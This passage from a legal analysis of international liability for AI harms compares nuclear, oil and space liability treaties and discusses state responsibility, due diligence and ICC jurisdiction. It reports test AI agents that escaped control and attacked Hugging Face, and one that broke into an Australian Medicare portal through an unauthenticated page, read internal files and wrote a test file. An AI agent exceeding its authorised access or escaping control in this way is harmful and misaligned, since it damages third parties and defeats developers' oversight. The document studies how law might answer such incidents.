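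Nuclear liability treaties do not help victims when the reactor's country has not joined them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna treaty in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the damage from Chernobyl.

### Oil spills

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted the English and French coasts. States responded with two treaties, one on the shipowner's liability and one on a compensation fund, and revised both in 1992. If a tanker now spills oil on a Spanish beach, hotel owners can sue in Spain, because the treaties give jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the damage occurred.

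A shipowner is strictly liable for oil pollution damage, according to the treaty texts in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). The exceptions are narrow, such as war or damage caused entirely by an outsider who intended it. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot or the company that chartered the ship, unless that party caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. The shipowner can try to recover the compensation it paid from whoever was at fault.

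The owner's limit depends on the size of the ship. For a ship of T tons, where T is more than 5,000, it is

SDR 4.51 million + SDR 631 × (T − 5,000)

up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million. The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker would pay at most about SDR 64.5 million, or $93 million. The owner loses this protection only by personally causing the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

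Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to the liability limit and keep a certificate on board. Victims can sue the insurer directly. Member states must also require this insurance from foreign ships that use their ports, so the rule also applies to owners whose governments never joined.

When the damage exceeds the shipowner's liability limit, an international fund raises the total compensation available to SDR 203 million. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, and IOPC Funds (2023) counted more than 420 of them. States can join a further fund that raises the total to SDR 750 million. By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion, an average of roughly $6 million per incident. The funds have a good record, but mostly with accidents much smaller than the catastrophes that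 worry AI researchers.

### Cosmos 954

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, states themselves accepted liability for spacecraft. The state that launches an object must pay for the damage it does on the ground, even if a private company built it. The treaty sets no cap on compensation and does not require insurance. The victim's government normally presents the claim through diplomats. If the two governments cannot settle within a year, either can call for a claims commission, but its award is binding only if both have agreed to that.

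The only formal claim under the treaty concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It behaved abnormally within weeks of its launch in September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The reactor should have burned up in the atmosphere, but some of the fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canadian teams searched for them until October.

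Canada's statement of claim is in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), in the document collection of JAXA, the Japanese space agency.

| Canadian dollars | Canada's costs | Sum claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January – 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| 21 April – 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| **Total** | **13,970,143.66** | **6,041,174.70** |
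| **Soviet payment, agreed April 1981** | | **3,000,000.00** |

Canada received just under half of its claim and about 21% of its costs. It had asked only for the extra expense of the search, not for wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It also left out interest and the cost of American help. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) point out in *After the Fall* that the Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability and that no tribunal heard the case.

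Cosmos 954 is an encouraging precedent for machines beyond anyone's control. Liability followed from the launch, so Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless or that anyone could still steer the satellite. A treaty could similarly make a developer liable because it trained a model, wherever the copies ended up.

But strict liability did not settle what counted as damage. The convention covers death, injury and damage to property. The debris hurt nobody, so Canada had to argue that land made unfit for use was damaged property. Most of Canada's expenses were for finding and removing the debris. The newer nuclear treaties and the oil treaties avoid this argument by expressly covering the cost of preventive measures. An AI treaty should do the same, because after a program escapes, most of the expense may come from finding its copies and cleaning computers.

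### The limits compared

| Treaty | Who is liable | First limit | More money | Where victims claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels (nuclear) | Operator | At least €700 million | Public funds up to a total of €1.5 billion | Country of the accident |
| Vienna, as amended in 1997 (nuclear) | Operator | At least SDR 300 million, part of which the state may pay | No shared fund | Country of the accident |
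| Supplementary Compensation (nuclear) | Operator | At least SDR 300 million | Shared fund of about £120 million | Country of the accident |
| Space Liability | Launching state | None | None | Through diplomats or a claims commission |
| Oil liability and funds | Shipowner | SDR 4.51–89.77 million, by size of ship | Up to a total of SDR 203 million, or SDR 750 million with the further fund | Country of the damage |

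### Trout's proposal for AI developers

The nuclear-style rules that Trout proposes for AI developers would apply only to "critical AI occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or damage to critical infrastructure. The July attack on Hugging Face might count if the definition included machines that break out of tests, but not if it required a very large loss.

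Trout wants liability for these events to be strict, exclusive and limited. A developer could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to reduce it. Victims could sue only the developer. If the July attack had qualified, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI but not the maker of the software store through which the agents escaped. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers offer more cover, because one accident cannot lead to claims against several of their customers.

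The nuclear treaties support exclusive liability, but they place it on the operator and protect the reactor's designer, the closest counterpart to a model's developer. The UK government gave protection for the nuclear supply chain as a reason to join the supplementary convention. Trout departs from this precedent because research he cites finds that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that operators can do less as models become more autonomous. The difference also disappears when a developer runs its own model, as OpenAI did in July, because the developer is then also the operator.

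Exclusive developer liability could protect businesses that misuse open-weight models. If a business removed a model's safeguards and used it recklessly, the victims could sue only the developer. The oil treaties suggest a solution. They protect people other than the shipowner from claims, unless those people caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

Trout also points to how the American nuclear industry polices itself. Members of one of its mutual insurers must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the government regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. American reactor operators also have a financial reason to watch each other, since all of them must contribute if an accident at any one plant is costly enough. The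 same rule for AI would make Anthropic help pay for a costly enough accident at OpenAI, which would give rivals a reason to demand inspections.

### How far models resemble reactors

At the end of 2021 the world had 442 operating reactors, each at a known location and supervised by a government. Regulators can refuse to license uninsured operators. Even within the nuclear industry, the liability treaties may not suit every technology. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Nuclear Third Party Liability for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2026) asked whether treaties written for large power stations are the best arrangement for small modular reactors.

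Training the most advanced models resembles nuclear power fairly closely, since it takes place in a few large data centres. If a government first created a licence for training, it could require insurance before training started. The comparison is weaker after training, because copies of a model can run in many countries and a machine that copied itself might have no operator.

This also makes it difficult to choose a court. If a developer in California trains a model in Ireland and a copy damages hospitals in Kenya, judges could disagree about where the accident happened. The oil rule is simpler because it would let the hospitals sue in Kenya, but a program that spread widely might lead to lawsuits in a hundred countries. The oil treaties deal with a smaller version of this problem by letting the shipowner deposit the full amount of its liability limit with one court, which divides the money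 among victims in proportion to their losses.

Nuclear damage also has physical limits. Fallout weakens with distance and radioactivity decays, so an insurer can estimate a worst case, but states set the treaty limits far below the cost of the worst accidents. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, or tens of billions of euros, compared with a limit of €1.5 billion under the Paris and Brussels treaties. A program that copies itself could do as much damage far away as nearby, and could keep causing harm until someone removed the last copy. The nuclear model is therefore more useful for accidents at a laboratory or data centre than for a machine that has spread beyond them.

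### Tran on compensation across borders

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares the nuclear treaties with other ways of paying for international harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines, without requiring proof of fault. The programmes reached war zones and countries with weak courts, and protected manufacturers from lawsuits that might have slowed production.

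A similar fund could help people harmed by AI in countries where few companies sell suitable insurance. Tran's main doubt is about who would pay. Governments could justify spending public money on vaccines because vaccination protected everyone. AI companies mostly work for profit, so a public fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies kept the gains. Tran finds public money easier to justify when a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

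The oil funds avoid this problem because the industry pays. An AI fund could charge companies that buy large amounts of computing power, much as the oil funds charge companies that receive large cargoes. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

Tran also asks who should be liable when several companies in different countries contribute to one product. In one example, a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. A rule that channelled all claims to the local firm might bankrupt it without compensating the patients. Channelling them to the American company would make it pay for mistakes that the local firm might have introduced. Trout's narrower proposal avoids many such cases because a chatbot's bad advice would rarely be catastrophic.

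When states negotiated the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling put efficiency ahead of justice, because a careless supplier could escape liability. Tran expects the same objection to an AI treaty, along with disputes about what counts as an AI incident. High insurance requirements could exclude poorer countries, and rivalry between the United States and China could prevent agreement. Tran recommends no particular design but thinks a workable system would probably combine strict liability, shared funds and channelling in some cases.

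### Capped or unlimited liability

A cap on liability seems to favour companies over victims. If an oil spill caused $100 billion of damage, the SDR 750 million available under all the oil treaties would cover about 1% of it. Aguirre's scheme has no cap. Some governments also prefer unlimited liability, and the revised Paris Convention lets its members choose it.

An operator with unlimited liability may still be unable to pay all the compensation it owes. Japanese law put no limit on the liability of TEPCO, the operator at Fukushima, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion for the plant. TEPCO could not have paid the compensation alone, so the Japanese state provided the money through a special body, and TEPCO and the other nuclear operators have been repaying it since.

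Trout therefore argues that a cap can improve on unlimited liability if it is well above what developers could pay and they must insure up to it. He thinks that without a cap, insurance for such large and uncertain risks would cost too much. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful and expects that they would scale back their work instead, which Aguirre would not count as a drawback.

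A low liability cap could be worse for victims than no cap. If a developer has $100 billion and a treaty limits its liability to $10 billion, victims cannot claim the other $90 billion. A better rule would require insurance up to a fixed sum and leave the developer's own assets open to claims beyond it, as Germany does with nuclear operators. Insurers would still have a definite maximum, but the developer would face the risk of bankruptcy that a cap removes.

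A compromise would keep the cap but withdraw it for serious misconduct, as the oil treaties do. Their test for misconduct is so hard to meet, however, that OpenAI would probably have kept its protection after the July attack. Its staff had seen warnings, but there is no evidence that they knew the agents would probably attack outsiders. An AI treaty could withdraw the cap more readily, for example when a developer continues a test without properly investigating an alarm.

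### Treaties that states did not bring into force

States usually adopt a treaty at a conference, but it takes effect only after enough of them ratify it. By 2024, three environmental liability treaties still had too few ratifications to take effect.

| Treaty | What it covered | Ratifications needed | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention (1993) | Activities dangerous to the environment | 3 | None |
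| Basel Protocol (1999) | Accidents with hazardous waste sent across borders | 20 | Well short |
| Kyiv Protocol (2003) | Industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes | 16 | 1 (Hungary) |

The Lugano Convention covered many industries, from chemical plants to genetically modified organisms, and set no cap on liability. Governments may have feared open-ended costs that insurers would not cover, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Basel and Kyiv protocols had financial limits and also failed to attract enough ratifications. A disaster is not enough to persuade states either. The Kyiv negotiations followed a cyanide spill in Romania that poisoned rivers in Hungary in 2000, yet only Hungary ratified the protocol.

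Who would pay and who would benefit probably explains more. The states that joined the Basel Protocol were mostly developing countries, which worried about receiving other countries' waste. The rich exporting countries, whose companies would have paid, largely stayed out. European Union members also had less need of the Lugano and Kyiv treaties after the EU adopted its own environmental liability rules in 2004.

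The nuclear and oil treaties benefited the states and companies that bore their costs. Reactor builders gained protection from lawsuits, operators in most countries gained a cap on their liability, and shipowners could trade in many countries under one set of rules. The oil treaties also let coastal states turn away uninsured ships. The United States still never joined the 1992 oil treaties, partly because it considered their liability limits too low. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, it passed its own law in 1990, which left individual American states free to impose unlimited liability.

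Practical details can also delay a treaty for years. The protocols that raised the limits on nuclear liability date from 2004 but took effect only in 2022. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes part of the delay to long discussions with insurers, who were uneasy about paying to restore the environment or providing cover for 30 years. EU members also had to ratify the protocols together.

A convention on chemicals and other hazardous cargo has taken even longer. States adopted it in 1996, but many struggled to report how much of this cargo they received, and the treaty's fund could not charge anyone without those figures. States simplified the system in 2010. IMO (2026), the UN's shipping agency, reports that the treaty met its conditions for entry into force in May 2026 and will take effect on 29 November 2027, with compensation limited to SDR 250 million per incident.

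An AI liability treaty would face most of these difficulties. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, would bear most of the cost, while many possible victims live elsewhere. Insurers have little experience of the risk, and states would have to agree on what to measure. Trout's cap and exclusive liability might attract American support because they would protect developers from unlimited claims in foreign courts. Other states might prefer to follow the oil treaties and require foreign developers to prove they are insured before selling in their markets. Victims could then claim against an insurer even if the developer's own government never joined the treaty.

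## When a state must answer for a developer within its borders

A country harmed by a foreign developer's machine can complain to the developer's home state even without a liability treaty, because the general law of state responsibility binds every state. It might argue that the harmful conduct is attributable to the home state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own. It might instead argue that the home state failed in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable measures to stop activity under its jurisdiction from seriously harming others.

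An incident in Australia in June 2026 is a useful test of both arguments because the victim was itself a government.

### The Medicare incident

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

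The agent found that it could send instructions to the server through the portal's public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

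OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the total delay at 84 days. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August checking and investigating the facts. It sent its warning to a public email address for reporting security flaws, where Services Australia's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

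The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman about the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

### When a developer's conduct counts as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of the main ones as customary international law. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains that, under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Four of the articles could make a developer's conduct attributable to a state.

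| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of state organs, such as ministries and the army | A defence laboratory trains and runs a machine |
| 5 | Acts of a body exercising public powers that the law has given it | A company decides visa applications by machine under a statute |
| 8 | Acts of people who follow the state's instructions or act under its direction or control | An intelligence agency tells a company to break into a foreign network |
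| 11 | Acts that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government endorses a company's break-in and decides to continue it |

On the published facts, none of these covers the Medicare breach. OpenAI is a private company, no American law gave it public powers for this test, and there is no evidence that an official ordered it. The US government has not adopted the breach either, which would require more than failing to condemn it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to prolong it.

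Attribution would be much easier if a state ran the machine itself. Under Article 7, a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Suppose an army launches a hacking program that attacks a hospital nobody chose as a target. The officers who launched the program are officials, though the program is not, and their decision to launch it is an act of the state. The state could hardly escape responsibility by arguing that the program departed from its instructions, since the same argument would fail if a soldier had done so.

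The victim would still have to identify an obligation that the launch breached. Mondaq points out that the Commission's articles set out the consequences of breaking an obligation but do not define the obligations themselves, and that many obligations concerning AI remain uncertain. For instance, international law gives little guidance on how thoroughly an army must test an autonomous system before using it.

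### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 is the most likely basis for holding a state responsible when its government works closely with a private developer, but courts have disagreed about how much control it requires. In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for the contras' killings and kidnappings. In 1986 the Court refused, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed these acts. The Court held the United States responsible only for its own acts, such as arming the contras and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

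In 1999 the appeals chamber of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes. It held that a state answers for the acts of an organised armed group if it has overall control of the group. The state must finance, train or equip the group and also help to organise or plan its military activity, but it need not direct each attack. The tribunal was deciding whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which affected the charges against Tadić, and not whether a state should pay reparation. When Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the overall control test stretched state responsibility too far, and it kept the stricter test.

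Suppose a government pays for a developer's data centre, lends it engineers and helps plan a campaign of cyber-espionage. The developer's agents then attack a foreign hospital that nobody had chosen as a target. Under the effective control test, the hospital's government must prove that the other government controlled the attack on the hospital, which it cannot do because nobody controlled it. A machine's acts therefore become harder to attribute to a state as people have less control over the machine.

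The overall control test seems more likely to be met because the government helped to plan the campaign. But the Yugoslav tribunal designed this test for armed groups with a chain of command, and for private individuals outside such groups it required specific instructions from the state. A developer is not an armed group, and its agents are not people whose acts the law can attribute to a state, even though they may be organised, as the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face were.

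Both tests measure a state's control over people, on the assumption that those people control what they do. But a state may have complete control over a developer who has no control over a runaway machine. The victim must therefore prove that the state controlled the last decision a person made, such as the decision to start the agents.

The Commission's commentary on Article 8 limits even this approach. A state that gives private parties lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. If a health ministry hired a company to research medical spending and the company's agent broke into a foreign server, the request would probably not make the break-in an act of the state. The victim would have a much stronger case if the ministry had ordered a tool for breaking into foreign servers and the tool had broken into the wrong one.

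In 2007, the International Court of Justice found that the massacre at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia, but it held Serbia responsible for breaching its own duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the massacre.

### The duty to prevent harm

No treaty imposes a comparable duty to prevent harm by AI, so a victim would have to rely on a more general duty, which courts and arbitrators first developed for other dangers. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also limited the smelter's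 emissions. Canada had agreed to answer for the smelter, so the tribunal did not have to decide how careful the Canadian government had been.

In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

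Britain could not search Albania for proof that the Albanian government knew about the mines. The Court did not presume that Albania knew about everything on its territory, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts could have seen anyone laying mines. A government complaining about a secret test in a foreign data centre would have the same difficulty and could also ask a court to accept circumstantial evidence.

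In 2001 the International Law Commission set out the duty in more detail in separate articles on preventing harm across borders. They apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. This includes activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers see advanced AI. The state where the activity takes place must require authorisation for it, have the risks assessed and inform the states likely to be affected. It must make a reasonable effort to prevent harm, so an accident does not prove a breach.

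On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change, in an opinion for the United Nations General Assembly. All the judges agreed that customary international law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard is stringent because the threat is so serious. States must pass and enforce suitable laws. They must also seek scientific information about the danger, so a government that chose not to seek it cannot plead ignorance.

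The opinion also explains how a state can answer for private companies without proof that it controls them. A court does not have to attribute an oil company's emissions to the state, because the wrongful conduct is the state's own failure to regulate the company. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a victim would not have to prove that the state controlled the developer, or that anyone controlled the machine. The court would examine what the government did while people could still test, restrict or stop the machine.

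Advisory opinions are not binding, though courts give them great weight. The comparison with climate change also has limits. Nearly every state has joined the main climate treaties and approves the summaries of an international scientific panel. A court deciding what a reasonable government should have done about carbon dioxide therefore has agreed targets and a large body of evidence, both of which it would lack for advanced AI.

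### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that a court would not need an AI treaty to find such a duty. The authors are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI might cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay in dealing with a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
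3. The principle is a general one that extends beyond the environment.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from such threats, including threats from private companies.

They conclude that states must already regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first premise requires only a risk that governments cannot sensibly ignore. Druzin and colleagues place AI among the dangers whose very existence scientists dispute, and they accept that self-improvement might slow down and stop. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language processing believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A belief that something could happen is weak evidence that it is probable. But in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal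 for the Law of the Sea required states to respond even to "plausible indications of potential risks". The incidents of 2026 are plausible indications that developers can lose control of some agents for a time. Extinction would require many further steps, so the incidents are a better reason to investigate that danger than to ban the technology.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. During the climate negotiations around that time, a spokesman for the small island states explained why they could not wait for scientific certainty: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This reasoning is even stronger for human extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the first accident.

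Critics such as the American law professor Cass Sunstein reply that the precautionary principle can forbid every option. A rule that slowed AI might delay new medicines, and people might die without them. Druzin and colleagues answer that AI's benefits do not justify delaying regulation when the possible loss is so great. But the Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", so a government may consider what a precaution costs. The principle is a better argument for safety tests than for stopping all research.

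The third premise is harder to accept. The paper supports it with treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and with a World Trade Organization (WTO) rule that lets states provisionally restrict food imports when the science is incomplete. But the paper also cites authorities against the premise. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel said it knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised the principle as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle covered only the environment. Later opinions from the law of the sea tribunal support the principle more strongly, but they concern the seabed and marine pollution.

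Druzin and colleagues also observe that existing AI laws do not address extinction. This is a reason to want new law, but the lack of state practice also counts against the existence of a customary rule. They avoid part of this problem by calling precaution a general principle of law, which can exist without much practice on AI but gives a government less guidance about what to do.

The paper's evidence for the fourth premise is better, though narrower than the premise itself. The 2011 opinion tied precaution to due diligence and required states to take all appropriate measures against damage by the mining companies they sponsor. In 2024 the same tribunal said that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle in 2009 in a case about the Romanian gold mine behind the cyanide spill of 2000.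 It held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public. In all of these cases, a treaty already imposed a duty, and precaution affected how carefully the state had to perform it. The paper's argument therefore depends on a similar duty for AI, which it bases on the right to life.

The Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky supports this last premise. In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she says that states must protect the right to life as well as respect it, and so must reduce massive risks even if their probability is low or unclear. She still wants new treaties, and she thinks the law has not sufficiently settled whether the company, the state or both would be liable for a disaster.

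The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified but China has only signed. The content of the duty is also uncertain because, according to Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, the exact scope of each human right varies between states.

The United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people on its own territory. An Australian injured in Australia by a program from California would then have no rights under the Covenant against the American government. The dispute hardly matters for extinction, because Americans would die too, and the precautions their government owed them would protect everyone else. The case for American responsibility under the Covenant is therefore stronger for a global catastrophe than for smaller accidents abroad.

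Even if all five premises are true, governments still have a wide choice of measures. A government that encourages its companies to regulate themselves can claim to be reducing the risk. A court could rule against a state that had never examined the danger, but it would find it much harder to rule that due diligence requires a licence for every large model. Druzin and colleagues make a reasonable case that states must assess the threat and respond to it, which is less than campaigners for binding rules on developers want.

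### What Australia would have to prove

The Medicare breach did not threaten anyone's life, so Australia would have to rely on the general duty to prevent harm to other states. It would have to show that the duty covers this kind of harm and that the harm was serious enough. It would also have to prove that the US government knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures. To get compensation, it would have to link that failure to its losses.

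The United States could reply that copying files is not transboundary harm. The Commission's articles on prevention cover activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences", and the early cases concerned fumes and mines. Some digital accidents would meet this condition, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's ventilators or making a dam release water. But the Medicare agent read files and wrote one small test file, and nobody reported physical damage.

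Australia could instead base its claim on the Corfu Channel judgment, because the Court referred there to acts contrary to the rights of other states, without mentioning physical damage. Australia would then have to show that the break-in violated a right, most obviously its sovereignty. But states disagree about whether entering a government computer without damaging it violates sovereignty. The British government, for example, has denied that there is a specific rule of this kind for cyber operations.

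States also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty online. France and the Netherlands say it is, while Israel and New Zealand have expressed doubt. A group of United Nations government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm. Australia's cautious 2017 statement says that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it. American lawyers would cite the condition that the state be aware of the act.

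They would also quote Albanese, who described the hack as minor, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Under the Commission's articles, harm is significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious, but unpublished statistics and file names might not reach even that level. Australia could answer that the duty depends on the risk as well as on what happened. OpenAI was testing an agent without normal safeguards on the open internet, and the next server might have held patients' records. This is Australia's better argument, but Australia would need evidence that such tests were likely to do significant harm.

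Knowledge may be the hardest element to prove. OpenAI did not notice the breach until August, and published accounts do not suggest that American officials knew of it earlier. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, but a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. Australia would have to argue that the United States should have known, because it let developers test powerful agents without requiring them to monitor and report what the agents did. The climate opinion supports this argument, since under it governments are expected to look for information about serious dangers. Australia's claim would be stronger if the Medicare breach had happened after OpenAI announced in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because the American government could no longer say that such escapes were unforeseeable.

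The law is also unsettled on what measures a reasonable government would have taken. American lawyers could point out that even the European Union's AI Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law either, so it would be accusing the United States of failing to do something it had not done itself. Australia could reply that the United States has a greater responsibility because it is home to the leading laboratories. The Commission's commentary partly supports this reply, since it states that the required care should be proportionate to the risk. But no treaty or settled practice establishes whether such care requires a licence, an inspection or only a reporting rule.

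Australia's chances might depend on which precaution it chose. A rule that cut test agents off from the internet would not suit a test of online research. Requiring normal safeguards whenever test agents use the real internet would have been practical, and OpenAI found that its ordinary product settings could make attacks on infrastructure far less likely. Requiring prompt reports would not have prevented the breach, but it could have let Services Australia close the flaw weeks sooner. Whether states must warn each other of such emergencies is a separate question.

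### What Australia could obtain

If Australia proved its case, the United States would owe it full reparation and, if circumstances required, assurances against repetition. Reparation for an incident like this might consist of a formal acknowledgement or apology and compensation for the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the portal. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian parliament. That apology came from a company and neither admitted nor settled any responsibility of the United States.

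Even if Australia proved a breach, it would have difficulty obtaining compensation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted it. The climate opinion likewise requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the injury. Australia would have to show that a particular American rule would probably have stopped this agent. A tribunal could also reduce the award if Australia had negligently contributed to the loss, for example by leaving the flaw in the portal. Australia would also need a court with jurisdiction over the United States, and it might not find one.

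Australia has not publicly made such a claim. It complained to OpenAI and looked to domestic law, although the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including deadlines for reporting incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The government is also considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by AI systems.

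These laws could also strengthen later claims against other states. The standard of due diligence changes with what governments know and do, so if many countries required developers to report escaped agents, a state that didn't would find it harder to defend itself. But if a machine escaped from a laboratory that the United States had properly licensed and inspected, the United States would owe other countries nothing under this rule, however great the damage. Under the space treaty, by contrast, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it took every reasonable precaution.

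## Who can be put on trial, and which courts can give binding judgments

If Australia won a case against the United States, OpenAI and its staff would owe nothing under the judgment. Anyone who wants to punish a developer or make it pay must find a court with jurisdiction over the defendant. Which courts have jurisdiction depends on whether the defendant is an engineer, a company or the machine itself.

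### Individuals and the Rome Statute

The main court for international crimes is the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which states created through a treaty, the Rome Statute. It tries only natural persons, meaning human beings. It normally has jurisdiction if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. The United States is not a member but Australia is, so an American engineer could in theory stand trial there for a crime in Australia. If the engineer acted from California, the judges would have to accept that the crime also took place in Australia, where it did its harm. In 2018 the court's judges took a similar view of the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, into Bangladesh, a member.

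The International Criminal Court can try four main crimes, and harm that a developer causes by accident would rarely fit any of them. The court takes only sufficiently grave cases, and it leaves those to national authorities if they are genuinely investigating.

| Crime | Condition that an accident would rarely meet |
|---|---|
| Genocide | The accused intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group |
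| Crimes against humanity | There is a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in line with the policy of a state or organisation |
| War crimes | The conduct is connected with an armed conflict |
| Aggression | The accused can control or direct a state's political or military action |

Breaking into a computer is not in itself a crime that the International Criminal Court can try, and Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. A careless developer whose machine killed a million people in peacetime might have committed no crime within the court's jurisdiction.

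Article 30 also normally requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. In 2014, the court's appeal judges interpreted this awareness as virtual certainty. Suppose the head of a laboratory approves the wartime use of a hacking agent, believing there is a 1 in 10 chance that it will shut down civilian hospitals. She is reckless, because she knowingly takes a serious risk, but a 1 in 10 chance is far from virtual certainty. The states that drafted the Statute considered adding recklessness to this general rule but left it out.

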